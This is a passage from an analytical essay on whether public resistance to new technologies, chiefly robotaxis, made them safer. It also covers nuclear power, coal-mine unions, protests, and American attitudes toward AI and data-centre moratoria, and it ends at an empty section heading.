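Waymo faced the same objections from the same officials as Cruise and won its permission on the same day. It did not have a crash like Cruise's or hide one from regulators, and it kept its permits. By June 2026 its cars had driven 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area without a human driver. The comparison suggests that opposition alone was not enough to stop a robotaxi company.

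The suspension order describes the car's movement after its first stop and Cruise's incomplete account of the crash, but does not mention protests or the city's complaints. The DMV could also suspend permits before the dispute began. The crash and the concealment therefore explain the end of Cruise much better than public opposition does.

The crash could still have happened if the city had won in August. The car was operating in Cruise's paid downtown service, which the city had asked the commission not to allow, but Cruise could still have sent the same car to the same corner to give free rides. A three-month pause would also have left that permission in place. A stricter decision would most plausibly have helped by keeping the fleet smaller, which would have made any particular crash less likely but would not have fixed the software.

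### Access for firefighters, notices for traffic violations

The complaints had a clearer effect on the rules. Phil Ting, a member of the California Assembly from San Francisco, wrote AB 1777, a bill to address them. His office's press release, *Ting's Legislation to Improve Public Safety When Autonomous Vehicles Operate* (2024), calls the bill a direct response to what had happened in San Francisco. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Transportation traced the problems in more detail in *AB 1777* (2024), which quotes the city's January 2023 letter about the 911 calls.

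The committee's analysis identifies several gaps in the rules. Police in San Francisco did not know whether they could issue a ticket when a driverless car committed a moving violation, or who would receive it. Companies that had moved from testing to full deployment did not have to report unplanned stops to the DMV, so the city learned of them only from 911 calls. The DMV could take away a company's permit but had no milder penalty.

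The DMV's new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, fill most of these gaps. They are set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to move a car by hand.
- Local emergency officials can close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
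- Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation.
- Companies must report cases in which a car becomes stuck.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area or speed, or the weather its cars drive in, without suspending the permit.

The city had asked three years earlier for limits on fleet size and area. The new rules let the DMV, but not the city, impose such limits when safety requires it.

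Most of these changes came from people who had dealt with the cars at fires and crime scenes. Like the bank staff in Bauer's thesis, they knew where the technology failed. Their requests, such as a telephone line that somebody answers, were also specific enough to put into a bill. Without them, the rules would very likely have been weaker or later. The crash also played a part, since Ting's office listed the dragging among the incidents behind the bill, but a faster telephone line would not have helped the Cruise car detect the woman underneath it.

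The traffic notices carry no automatic fine and may not have much force. Police could issue them from 1 July 2026, and companies have 72 hours to respond, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026). Ting told Mission Local that he wanted the DMV to learn what was going wrong on the streets, and that penalty points don't matter to a company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, said that a fine of several hundred dollars would hardly matter to a large company and that the important thing is what happens after the notice.

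Nobody has published figures showing whether robotaxis now obstruct fire crews less often. The problem had not gone away by September 2026, when San Diego's council called for more safeguards. Driverless taxis had made headlines in the preceding months for getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Some of California's rules had not yet taken effect.

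### Cones, fires and human monitors

In the summer of 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel found that placing a traffic cone on the hood of a driverless car would stop it until someone removed the cone. Videos of the tactic spread widely in the weeks before the commission's vote, but the expansion was still approved. There is little sign that the cones changed a rule or a design. A car stopped by a cone also blocks the road, and blocked roads were one of the city's main complaints about the cars.

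Arson achieved even less. A crowd burned an empty Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024. In June 2025 people set fire to several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and Waymo temporarily stopped serving part of the city. Those fires had more to do with immigration policy than with automation, and the cars were easy targets because they had no driver to defend them. Waymo had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles by June 2026.

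Bills requiring a human on board would have a greater effect if they passed. In 2024 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed California's AB 2286, which would have required a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The DMV's 2026 rules allowed companies to apply to run heavy driverless trucks after testing them with a safety driver.

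The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi. The proposal guaranteed the monitor at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026). Some council members cited both safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and on 15 October 2026 the council failed to override the veto in a 7–5 vote (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters plan to try again.

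A human monitor in every robotaxi might catch some mistakes, such as a car driving into an emergency scene. But a company that has to pay those monitors loses most of its reason to remove the driver, so requiring them would probably keep robotaxis out of the city. Owners of New York buildings could afford to keep operators in automatic elevators for a few years because they were already paying them, while a robotaxi company entering a new city can go elsewhere.

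New York State is a clearer example of delay. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. San Diego's council, by contrast, could only pass a resolution asking for local control (*City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026). In 2023 the California commission refused a similar request from Los Angeles.

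Fear alone has had little effect on robotaxis. In a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, about six in ten American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Waymo often compares this fear with that of early passengers in automatic elevators. People who are afraid can take another taxi, and enough others ride to keep the cars busy. Rogelberg connects the Minneapolis ordinance with public concern, which suggests that fear matters mainly when it gives politicians a reason to act.

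### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash counts and compares them with those of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The comparison covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. The human crash rate comes from police records and the miles people drive in each city, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

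The first three rows of this table follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports. The remaining rows are its own counts.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
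| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, which account for nearly half of its injury crashes.

Chance could have affected the results, especially in the first row, which has only three serious crashes. The usual 95 percent range for the underlying number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85 and 99 percent. For all injury crashes, the same calculation gives 79 to 85 percent. These ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human comparison.

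Peer-reviewed studies support the general picture, although Waymo's own staff wrote them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark. An earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023, the month of the Cruise crash. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

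Waymo chose the methods and benefits from the result, which is the most obvious reason to doubt it. This is less of a problem than it would be with a private dataset, because the crash reports come from a federal reporting scheme and outsiders can download the list and repeat the calculation. The human injury rate is easier to dispute, because Waymo raises it to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 percent lower. The human rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to erase the difference.

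Waymo may also undercount serious crashes. It counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Even if the true number were nine rather than three, the reduction would still be 84 percent.

The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober professional in a new car would probably have fewer crashes, so replacing taxi drivers with Waymo's cars may save fewer people than the table implies. Some of the benefit may come from the new car rather than the driving software.

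The comparison also omits some of the harm that San Francisco complained about. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases do not list untouched vehicles either. The table would not include a crash in which a driver swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a cyclist, or the death of a patient whose ambulance was delayed by a robotaxi. Nobody has counted such cases, but they are probably rare compared with the roughly 840 injury crashes that the cars avoided.

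Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. At the average American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance.

### School buses

A car can also drive dangerously for a long time without hitting anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke this rule, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases.

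NHTSA began a preliminary investigation in October 2025. In December Waymo issued a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update that it said it had finished by mid-November. Most of the violations NHTSA has identified came later. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. It is also investigating a crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car struck a child.

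The school bus problem is a good argument for listening to local complaints even when overall crash figures are excellent. The school districts noticed a specific fault that could kill a child and would have shown up in crash statistics only after a child had been hit. Their evidence led to a software change within months, much sooner than San Francisco's complaints led to new rules. But the change does not seem to have solved the problem, so it is too early to count it as a fall in the hazard rate.

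### Forecasting the cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves built RAND's model of driverless cars in 2017, when the cars had almost no crash record. They did not expect testing to settle whether the cars were safe, because proving it on real roads before launch would take decades, according to the press release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). They asked instead how safe the cars should be before regulators let people use them, and compared thresholds of 10, 75 and 90 percent fewer deaths per mile than the average human driver.

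The calculation starts with a forecast of how many miles Americans will drive each year, $M_t$. An adoption curve then gives the share of those miles that driverless cars drive, $s_t$. The model also needs a death rate per mile for human drivers, $g_t$, and one for driverless cars, $h_t$, and both can improve over time. Leaving aside any extra travel that the cars encourage, the lives saved over the whole period are

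$$L = \sum_t M_t s_t (g_t - h_t)$$

This is the harm sum from the start, rearranged to show the difference the new technology makes. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves calculated the result for each threshold in 500 scenarios with different assumptions about introduction, adoption and improvement. Over 15 years, the 10 percent threshold saved more lives in nearly all scenarios. Over 30 years, it did so in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

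A simplified example shows why launching early saves more lives. Suppose that without driverless cars, 39,345 Americans would die on the roads every year, as in 2024. Under one policy, driverless cars launch now, 10 percent safer than human drivers, and improve by 10 percentage points a year until they are 90 percent safer. Under the other, they launch in ten years, already 90 percent safer. In both cases, they drive 4 percent of all miles in their first year and 4 percentage points more each year after that.

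After 20 years, the early launch has saved about 279,000 lives and the late launch about 78,000. Only 59,000 of the lives saved by the early launch come from the first ten years, when the cars are still improving. Most of its lead comes afterwards, when the cars are equally safe under both launches but drive 44 to 80 percent of miles under the early one and only 4 to 40 percent under the late one. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on slow adoption as on the first cars being better than human drivers.

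Current data contradict some of the model's assumptions. In their first 7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so regulators never had to decide whether to accept a marginal improvement. That reduction would have passed the 75 percent threshold if it also held for deaths. The estimate rests on only about three crashes, but the much larger sample since then has given a similar result. Waymo achieved this with a small fleet in limited areas, so it did not need mass adoption to learn to drive safely.

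Adoption has been far slower than the model implies for an early launch. Waymo has driven 271 million miles over several years, less than 0.01 percent of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024 alone. At that scale, few lives have been lost to political resistance so far, and the high cost of entering each new city has probably slowed adoption more than any protest.

The model also treats driverless cars as one technology with one death rate. Cruise and Waymo had different software and different attitudes to regulators, so a threshold for the whole industry would have been little use in San Francisco in 2023. Kalra's worry that a single crash could stop the industry was too pessimistic in this case, because regulators punished Cruise, the company responsible, but not Waymo.

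The argument against delay is nevertheless stronger now than in 2017, because it rests on a measured record. Replacing 10 million miles of human driving a year with Waymo's cars would prevent an estimated 31 injury crashes, including about two with serious injuries. At Phoenix's lower crash rates, it would prevent about 14. The real reduction would be smaller, because robotaxis also drive some miles empty and take some passengers from buses. But injury crashes would increase only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving.

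### Later, stricter or safer?

Resistance has delayed robotaxis in New York State and may also delay them in Minneapolis. It delayed Waymo very little in San Francisco because the commission rejected the city's request for limits. Cruise's service there ended because of a crash and the company's incomplete account of it.

The rules changed mainly because officials complained. Robotaxi companies now have to answer firefighters quickly and clear emergency scenes, neither of which was required in 2023. These rules are for safety rather than reassurance, since a passenger would hardly notice them.

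It is not possible to show that public resistance lowered the hazard rate. Waymo's recorded injury rate was already low in October 2023, before Ting's bill existed, and has since risen from 0.41 to 0.67 per million miles, though the difference could be due to chance or to the different mix of cities. Suspending Cruise made the average robotaxi safer by removing cars with a dangerous fault from the road, but the protests had little to do with the suspension.

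If the new rules have reduced harm, robotaxis should be blocking fewer fire engines and delaying fewer ambulances. San Francisco had to count these incidents from 911 calls. The DMV's new reports on stuck vehicles should allow a better count, but there is no equivalent record from before the rules to compare it with.

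## When resistance changed safety and when it did not

Accident figures do not show that resistance made the technology safer in any of the seven cases. Objectors won rules aimed at real hazards in the disputes over nuclear reactors, Sedasys and robotaxis, but nobody has compared the harm before and after those rules. The cockpit has two rows in this table because the disputes over the flight engineer and the second pilot went differently.

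| Case | Resisters and their demand | Timing | Design or rules | Hazard rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm and textile machines | Workers wanted to protect pay and jobs | Threshing machines up to ten years later in some districts | Guards in 1878, for other reasons | No effect | Fair on timing |
| Telephone exchanges | Operators wanted to keep their jobs | No clear delay | No change | Hardly any hazard to begin with | Good, from almost 3,000 cities |
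| Elevators | Passengers and tenants wanted an operator or lobby attendant | Short delays in some buildings | Recorded voices, lobby attendants | Probably no effect | Weak, with no comparable accident rates |
| Flight engineers | Pilots wanted a third crew member | Two-pilot 737s nine to thirteen years later at some airlines | A more realistic certification trial | No measurable effect | Good, though a small effect is possible |
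| Solo cruising | Pilots want two pilots on every flight | Decision three years later, mostly for technical reasons | Rules now favour aids for two pilots, mainly because of a study | Not yet in use | Weak on the unions' influence |
| Nuclear power | Mass movements wanted reactors stopped or made safer | Fewer reactors, early closures in Germany | Stricter cooling rules in 1973, larger reforms after accidents | Fell, mostly for other reasons | Good on the German closures, mixed on the rest |
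| Sedasys | Anaesthetists wanted better data and protection against deep sedation | American approval three years after Europe's | Extra training, a dedicated monitor, an anaesthetist on site | Plausibly lower | Weak, because the company stopped the follow-up studies |
| Robotaxis | City officials wanted limits and clear emergency scenes, unions a human on board | Little delay in San Francisco, more in New York State | Rules on emergency access | No measurable effect yet | Good on crashes, weak on the rules |

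### What the successes had in common

Six yes-or-no conditions might explain why some objectors won a useful rule and others did not. These conditions allow 64 combinations, and the table has eight rows, so the cases can show where a condition fails but cannot prove that any condition works.

All three groups of successful objectors named a specific hazard: reactor fuel overheating in an accident, patients slipping into deeper sedation than intended, and cars getting in the way of fire engines. Officials could write a rule about each. But the airline pilots were just as specific in 1981, when they said that a third crew member would spot other aircraft, and the task force found little merit in the claim. A specific complaint is easier to test, but the test may not support it.

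**Experience with the machine.** Firefighters knew how robotaxis behaved at fires because they had seen it. Farm labourers also knew threshing machines well, but they asked for winter work rather than safety guards. Scientists and local opponents won the 1973 reactor cooling rules, although they did not run reactors. Experience helps people find a machine's faults, but they may have a more pressing grievance.

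**A regulator that can test the complaint and order a change** is the condition with the fewest exceptions. All three successes had one, and the Swing rioters did not. But California's utilities commission heard about the 92 unplanned stops in 2023 and set no limits. The useful rules came almost three years later from another agency, after the legislature passed a new law.

**Whether the design could be altered** explains very little, because almost every machine in the table could be. The cost to the owner seems to matter more. A rail for a threshing machine cost less than a pound, and answering calls from fire crews is cheap for a company with a large fleet. But requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi, or an anaesthetist near every Sedasys, removes much of the saving that made the machine worth buying. Such a rule mostly delays the technology, even if it also prevents some harm.

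Objections that come early may be easier to address. Bauer estimated that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after first commercial use for nuclear power, 12 to 15 years for information technology and 8 to 10 years for biotechnology. Earlier objections reach engineers before they have settled the design, but also before there is much accident data to test the objections against.

Regulators and engineers changed reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and California suspended Cruise three weeks after its car dragged a pedestrian. But an accident is not always necessary, since the cooling rules of 1973 came before any of the famous disasters. An accident can also make resistance more harmful, because it increases the pressure for any response, including a bad one. After Fukushima, Germany closed working reactors and burned more coal.

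The danger of the method being replaced determines how much harm a delay does, but it has little to do with whether anyone improves the design. The flail was safer than the threshing machine, while coal was far more dangerous than the reactors that Germans wanted closed. People do not seem to resist less when the alternative is more dangerous, since the largest movement in the table opposed nuclear power.

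All three successes involved a specific complaint, a regulator able to check it and a change that somebody could make. The flight engineers' dispute had these too, but it produced no measurable gain in safety. Its main complaint was largely wrong, though nobody could have been sure of that before the task force checked.

### Evidence from unionised workplaces

Researchers have studied thousands of workplaces where organised workers press employers about safety. Most of these workers are not resisting automation, but they know the equipment and can call on government inspectors, so their record helps test two of the conditions.

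Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injuries per hour worked in American underground coal mines with and without a union from 1993 to 2010. She had quarterly records for 2,635 mines, of which 355 were unionised for at least part of the period. Her statistical model allowed for each mine's size, age, productivity, district and recent safety record. She separated traumatic injuries, meaning deaths and visible injuries such as fractures, burns and amputations, from others such as repetitive strain.

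| Difference at unionised mines | All mines | Only mines that gained or lost a union |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | +35% | +38% |
| All injuries | +15% | +21% |
| Traumatic injuries | −24% | −10% |
| Deaths | −65% | −62% |

For all mines, the 95 percent range is a reduction of 14 to 32 percent for traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent for deaths. The odd pattern of more injuries but fewer deaths probably comes from reporting. A mine can hardly hide a death, but a miner without a union may not report a sore back for fear of losing his job. The death counts are therefore more reliable, although they are small, at 75 in unionised mines and 278 in the others.

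Unionised mines may differ from other mines in ways the model leaves out, such as how experienced their miners are. Comparing each mine with itself, before and after it gained or lost a union, removes some of these differences. The reduction in deaths remains in that comparison, but the reduction in traumatic injuries shrinks and could be due to chance. Morantz gives the comparison little weight because only 166 mines changed status, and more than half of them went through another upheaval at about the same time, such as a new operator or a collapse in output. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case her main estimates understate the benefit.

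Studies of the 1970s had found no such benefit, and some found more injuries at unionised mines. Poor reporting may explain part of this, but Morantz suspects that the union also became better at safety work. From the 1980s it put more effort into training each mine's safety committee. Committee members could accompany federal inspectors, and the union's contract allowed the committee to shut a hazardous section. In 1978, when labour relations were still very hostile, American miners held 414 strikes at bituminous coal mines. The clear reduction in traumatic injuries appears only after 1998, when relations were calmer. Closing one hazardous section is more precise than a strike, which stops the safe sections too.

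This comparison of mines also misses any benefit that reached all of them. The union played a major part in passing the Coal Act of 1969, which led to federal safety enforcement at every coal mine. If the law prevented as many deaths at non-union mines as at unionised ones, the comparison would not show its effect.

The evidence from other industries is weaker. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) compared workplaces where employees had narrowly voted for a union with workplaces where they had narrowly voted against one. Because the votes were close, the two groups should be similar in other ways. Unionisation had no detectable effect on the average accident rate. It did lower rates in workplaces that already had fewer than two cases a year per 100 full-time workers, particularly in manufacturing and where the union represented many people. The results for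 the most dangerous workplaces were inconclusive.

Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, also studied close elections and found that a union victory led to more federal safety inspections. This fits the idea that organised workers help by bringing in a regulator. But the unchanged average accident rate suggests that more inspections do not always prevent injuries. The coal miners' union may have done better because its committees could stop work themselves.

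### Protests that stopped a technology

Some protesters want to stop a technology altogether. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates how much protest contributed to several bans, cancellations and phase-outs. Each estimate is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. For example, if a ban had an 80 percent chance with protests and 40 percent without, the protests contributed 40 percentage points.

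| Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of Harvard's SCoPEx experiment | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on chlorofluorocarbons, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons, late 1960s | 1 to 15 |

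Harrison warns that he spent only two to four hours on each case and discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. The ranges are best read as informed guesses, though he studied the genetically modified crops case at greater length in separate work. The ranges cover only whether the protests stopped something, not whether people were safer as a result.

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make the plants resist pests. European opposition to them grew quickly between 1996 and 1999, while newspapers were covering mad cow disease and a cloned sheep, which were unrelated to the crops. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and major supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. The EU then approved no new modified crops from 1999 to 2002. By 2018 European farmers were planting less than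 100,000 hectares of modified crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The halt probably did little for safety. TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, describes the evidence against the activists' warnings about health and the environment as robust. If the crops were about as safe as ordinary ones, resistance had almost no hazard to reduce. It may have done some harm by keeping farmers on the older method, which in the case of pest-resistant crops often means spraying more insecticide.

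Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in aerosols, refrigerators and foam, support the protesters' case better. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light, and environmental groups publicised the idea. The first American bans followed in 1977. Manufacturers could not make CFCs harmless to the ozone layer but could develop substitutes, so the safety measure was to stop using CFCs. Harrison gives protest a smaller part, 1 to 10 percentage points, in the stricter international rules that followed from 1990, which experts advising governments had also pushed for.

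The two campaigns differed mainly in the hazard and the substitute. European activists seem to have had more influence on modified crops than American activists had on CFCs, but the CFC campaign probably prevented more harm.

### Does resistance mostly protect incumbents?

Calestous Juma, a Harvard professor, argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), a study of 600 years of opposition to new technology, that unacknowledged economic concerns often lie behind legitimate worries about health and the environment. When mechanical refrigeration threatened the ice trade in the nineteenth century, a debate began over whether refrigerated food was safe. American legislators used rules on taxing, labelling and sale to hold back margarine. In Juma's account, the opponents of genetically modified crops included farming interests with close ties to the pesticide industry.

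A review published by the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, emphasises incumbents who turn to politics against their competitors. Juma's own explanation was broader. He said in *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, an interview about the book in The Conversation, that people resist the loss of income, identity, worldview or power. This applies equally well to the farm labourers and the anti-nuclear movement, but because it fits nearly every dispute, it can't be used to predict which ones will make a technology safer.

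The table has only eight rows, but they give some support to the narrower claim about incumbents, that people with jobs at stake are worse judges of danger. In five rows, the main resisters were workers who stood to lose jobs or income, and of these only the anaesthetists plausibly made anything safer. In the other three, the main resisters were passengers and tenants, anti-nuclear campaigners, and city officials, and two of those three groups won rules aimed at a real hazard.

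The coal miners are an exception. They too had wages to protect, but their union seems to have prevented deaths. Their demands included a safer mine, whereas the telephone operators and farm labourers wanted the machine gone or their income back. A financial interest is therefore a reason to check a safety claim, but not a reason to dismiss it. Juma also warned that scientific evidence alone may harden opposition if nobody deals with the underlying loss. Addressing job losses separately, through retraining or compensation, would make it easier to see which safety complaints remain.

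### The disputes nobody remembers

All seven cases are well known because they left plenty of evidence, and this may distort the comparison. Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas spread, described a similar problem in an early-1980s edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*. He thought that the more than 3,000 publications on the subject by then covered successes too much and failures too little. Organisations that promote innovations paid for much of the research. Researchers can also interview the users of a successful product but find few traces of a rejected one.

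The gap is worse for safety, because a technology that nobody uses has no accidents. SCoPEx was meant to study how reflective particles in the upper atmosphere might cool the planet. Its researchers planned a first flight in northern Sweden that would have released no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, and Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The later flights never took place, so there is no record of whether they would have caused damage.

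Missing records of this kind make resisters look more mistaken than they were. Suppose people resist 100 technologies, of which 20 are dangerous, and their resistance stops half of the dangerous ones and a tenth of the safe ones. That leaves 10 dangerous and 72 safe technologies in use. Someone who judges the resisters by accident records will conclude that they were right about 10 of 82 technologies, or 12 percent, when they were right about 20 percent. The resisters get neither credit for the 10 dangerous technologies they stopped nor blame for the 8 safe ones that people had to do without.

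Quiet objections are also missing from the record. If a tester complains about a fault and an engineer fixes it before launch, there is no strike or lawsuit for a historian to find. We know about the Swiss bank staff in Bauer's thesis only because he happened to be studying them. Disputes tend to become famous when the company refuses to change or the two sides want incompatible things, so the famous cases probably understate how often an objection improves a design.

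Rogers suggested following innovations while they were still spreading and comparing a success with a failure in the same setting. The studies of coal mines and union elections avoid part of the problem by including workplaces where nothing memorable happened. For new machines, the equivalent would be a record of every complaint users and bystanders make from the first trial onwards, including complaints about products the maker later abandons.

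## What people resist in AI, and what they have stopped

Researchers can study resistance to AI while it is happening, as Rogers recommended for new technologies. Pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about AI for several years, and a legal researcher has collected local rules against *data centres*, the buildings whose computers train and run AI systems. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI.

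### More worry, more use

Pew Research Center (2026) asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that this share was 52 percent in June 2026, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The June survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

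Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then. Among adults under 30, however, it kept rising, from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

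In another poll, from late September 2026, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 people for the poll. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

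People in most other countries Pew has surveyed are less worried about AI than Americans are. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 percent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed before ChatGPT appeared, trust had fallen while use had grown.

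The same thing has happened in America. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent in November, while the share who never did fell from 51 to 38 percent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent over the same months. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that use was still rising while opinions were getting worse. By then about one adult in four used a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

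Many people who distrust AI keep using it. Some find it useful, and others have little choice when their employer expects it or a search engine puts an AI answer at the top of the page. Companies lose little money from users who worry but stay, so consumer refusal has had little effect so far. Distrust has had more effect when people acted as voters, parents or union members.

### Five things people object to

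"Resistance to AI" covers several disputes, and people involved in one may not care about the others. *AI agents* are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Target | What resistance has stopped or changed | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Hundreds of local pauses, some bans, a one-year pause on permits in New York | Mostly bills, water, noise and land, sometimes health |
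| Job loss | Limits on AI in some union contracts | Pay, credit and employment |
| AI in schools | Bans by some school districts | Mostly learning and cheating, partly safety |
| Chatbots for children | Restrictions on under-18s at a companion-chatbot company | Safety |
| AI agents | No contract or moratorium on a similar scale | Errors and loss of human control |

Resistance to AI has stopped the most when people's stated reasons had the least to do with the dangers of AI itself. A town council can block a data centre because the centre needs land, power and a permit, but councils don't issue permits for AI agents that run on computers in another state.

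### Pauses on data centres

By April 2026, at least 222 American communities had paused data centres, solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026). About 207 of these pauses, or moratoria, covered data centres. The typical pause lasts a year. Local governments adopted 173 data-centre moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, and the total was above 300 by late October, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026).

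On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio had 21 of the contests, and several of its towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

Supporters of these measures complained mainly about water, electricity, noise and the amount of land used, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Bommarito's documents, the most common reason for a pause was that the zoning code had no category for data centres. A very large data centre can use as much electricity as a city but employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers. In a Politico poll included in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of people would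 support a data centre in their area, but only 23 percent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12 percent if it added $50.

Some complaints about data centres concern health. DeKalb County, Georgia, cited exhaust from diesel generators when it paused data centres in July 2025. But hardly any of the stated grounds concern what the AI itself might do. The clearest exception is a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, which would stop new construction until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a guide by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers.

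New York's pause is the most prominent. In June 2026 the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and on 14 July she instead ordered a narrower pause that stops the state for a year from issuing certain environmental permits to data centres above 50 megawatts. Officials are to use the year to study the effects on energy demand, water and air, but not AI safety, and to draw up guidance for towns that negotiate with developers.

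### How much the pauses delayed

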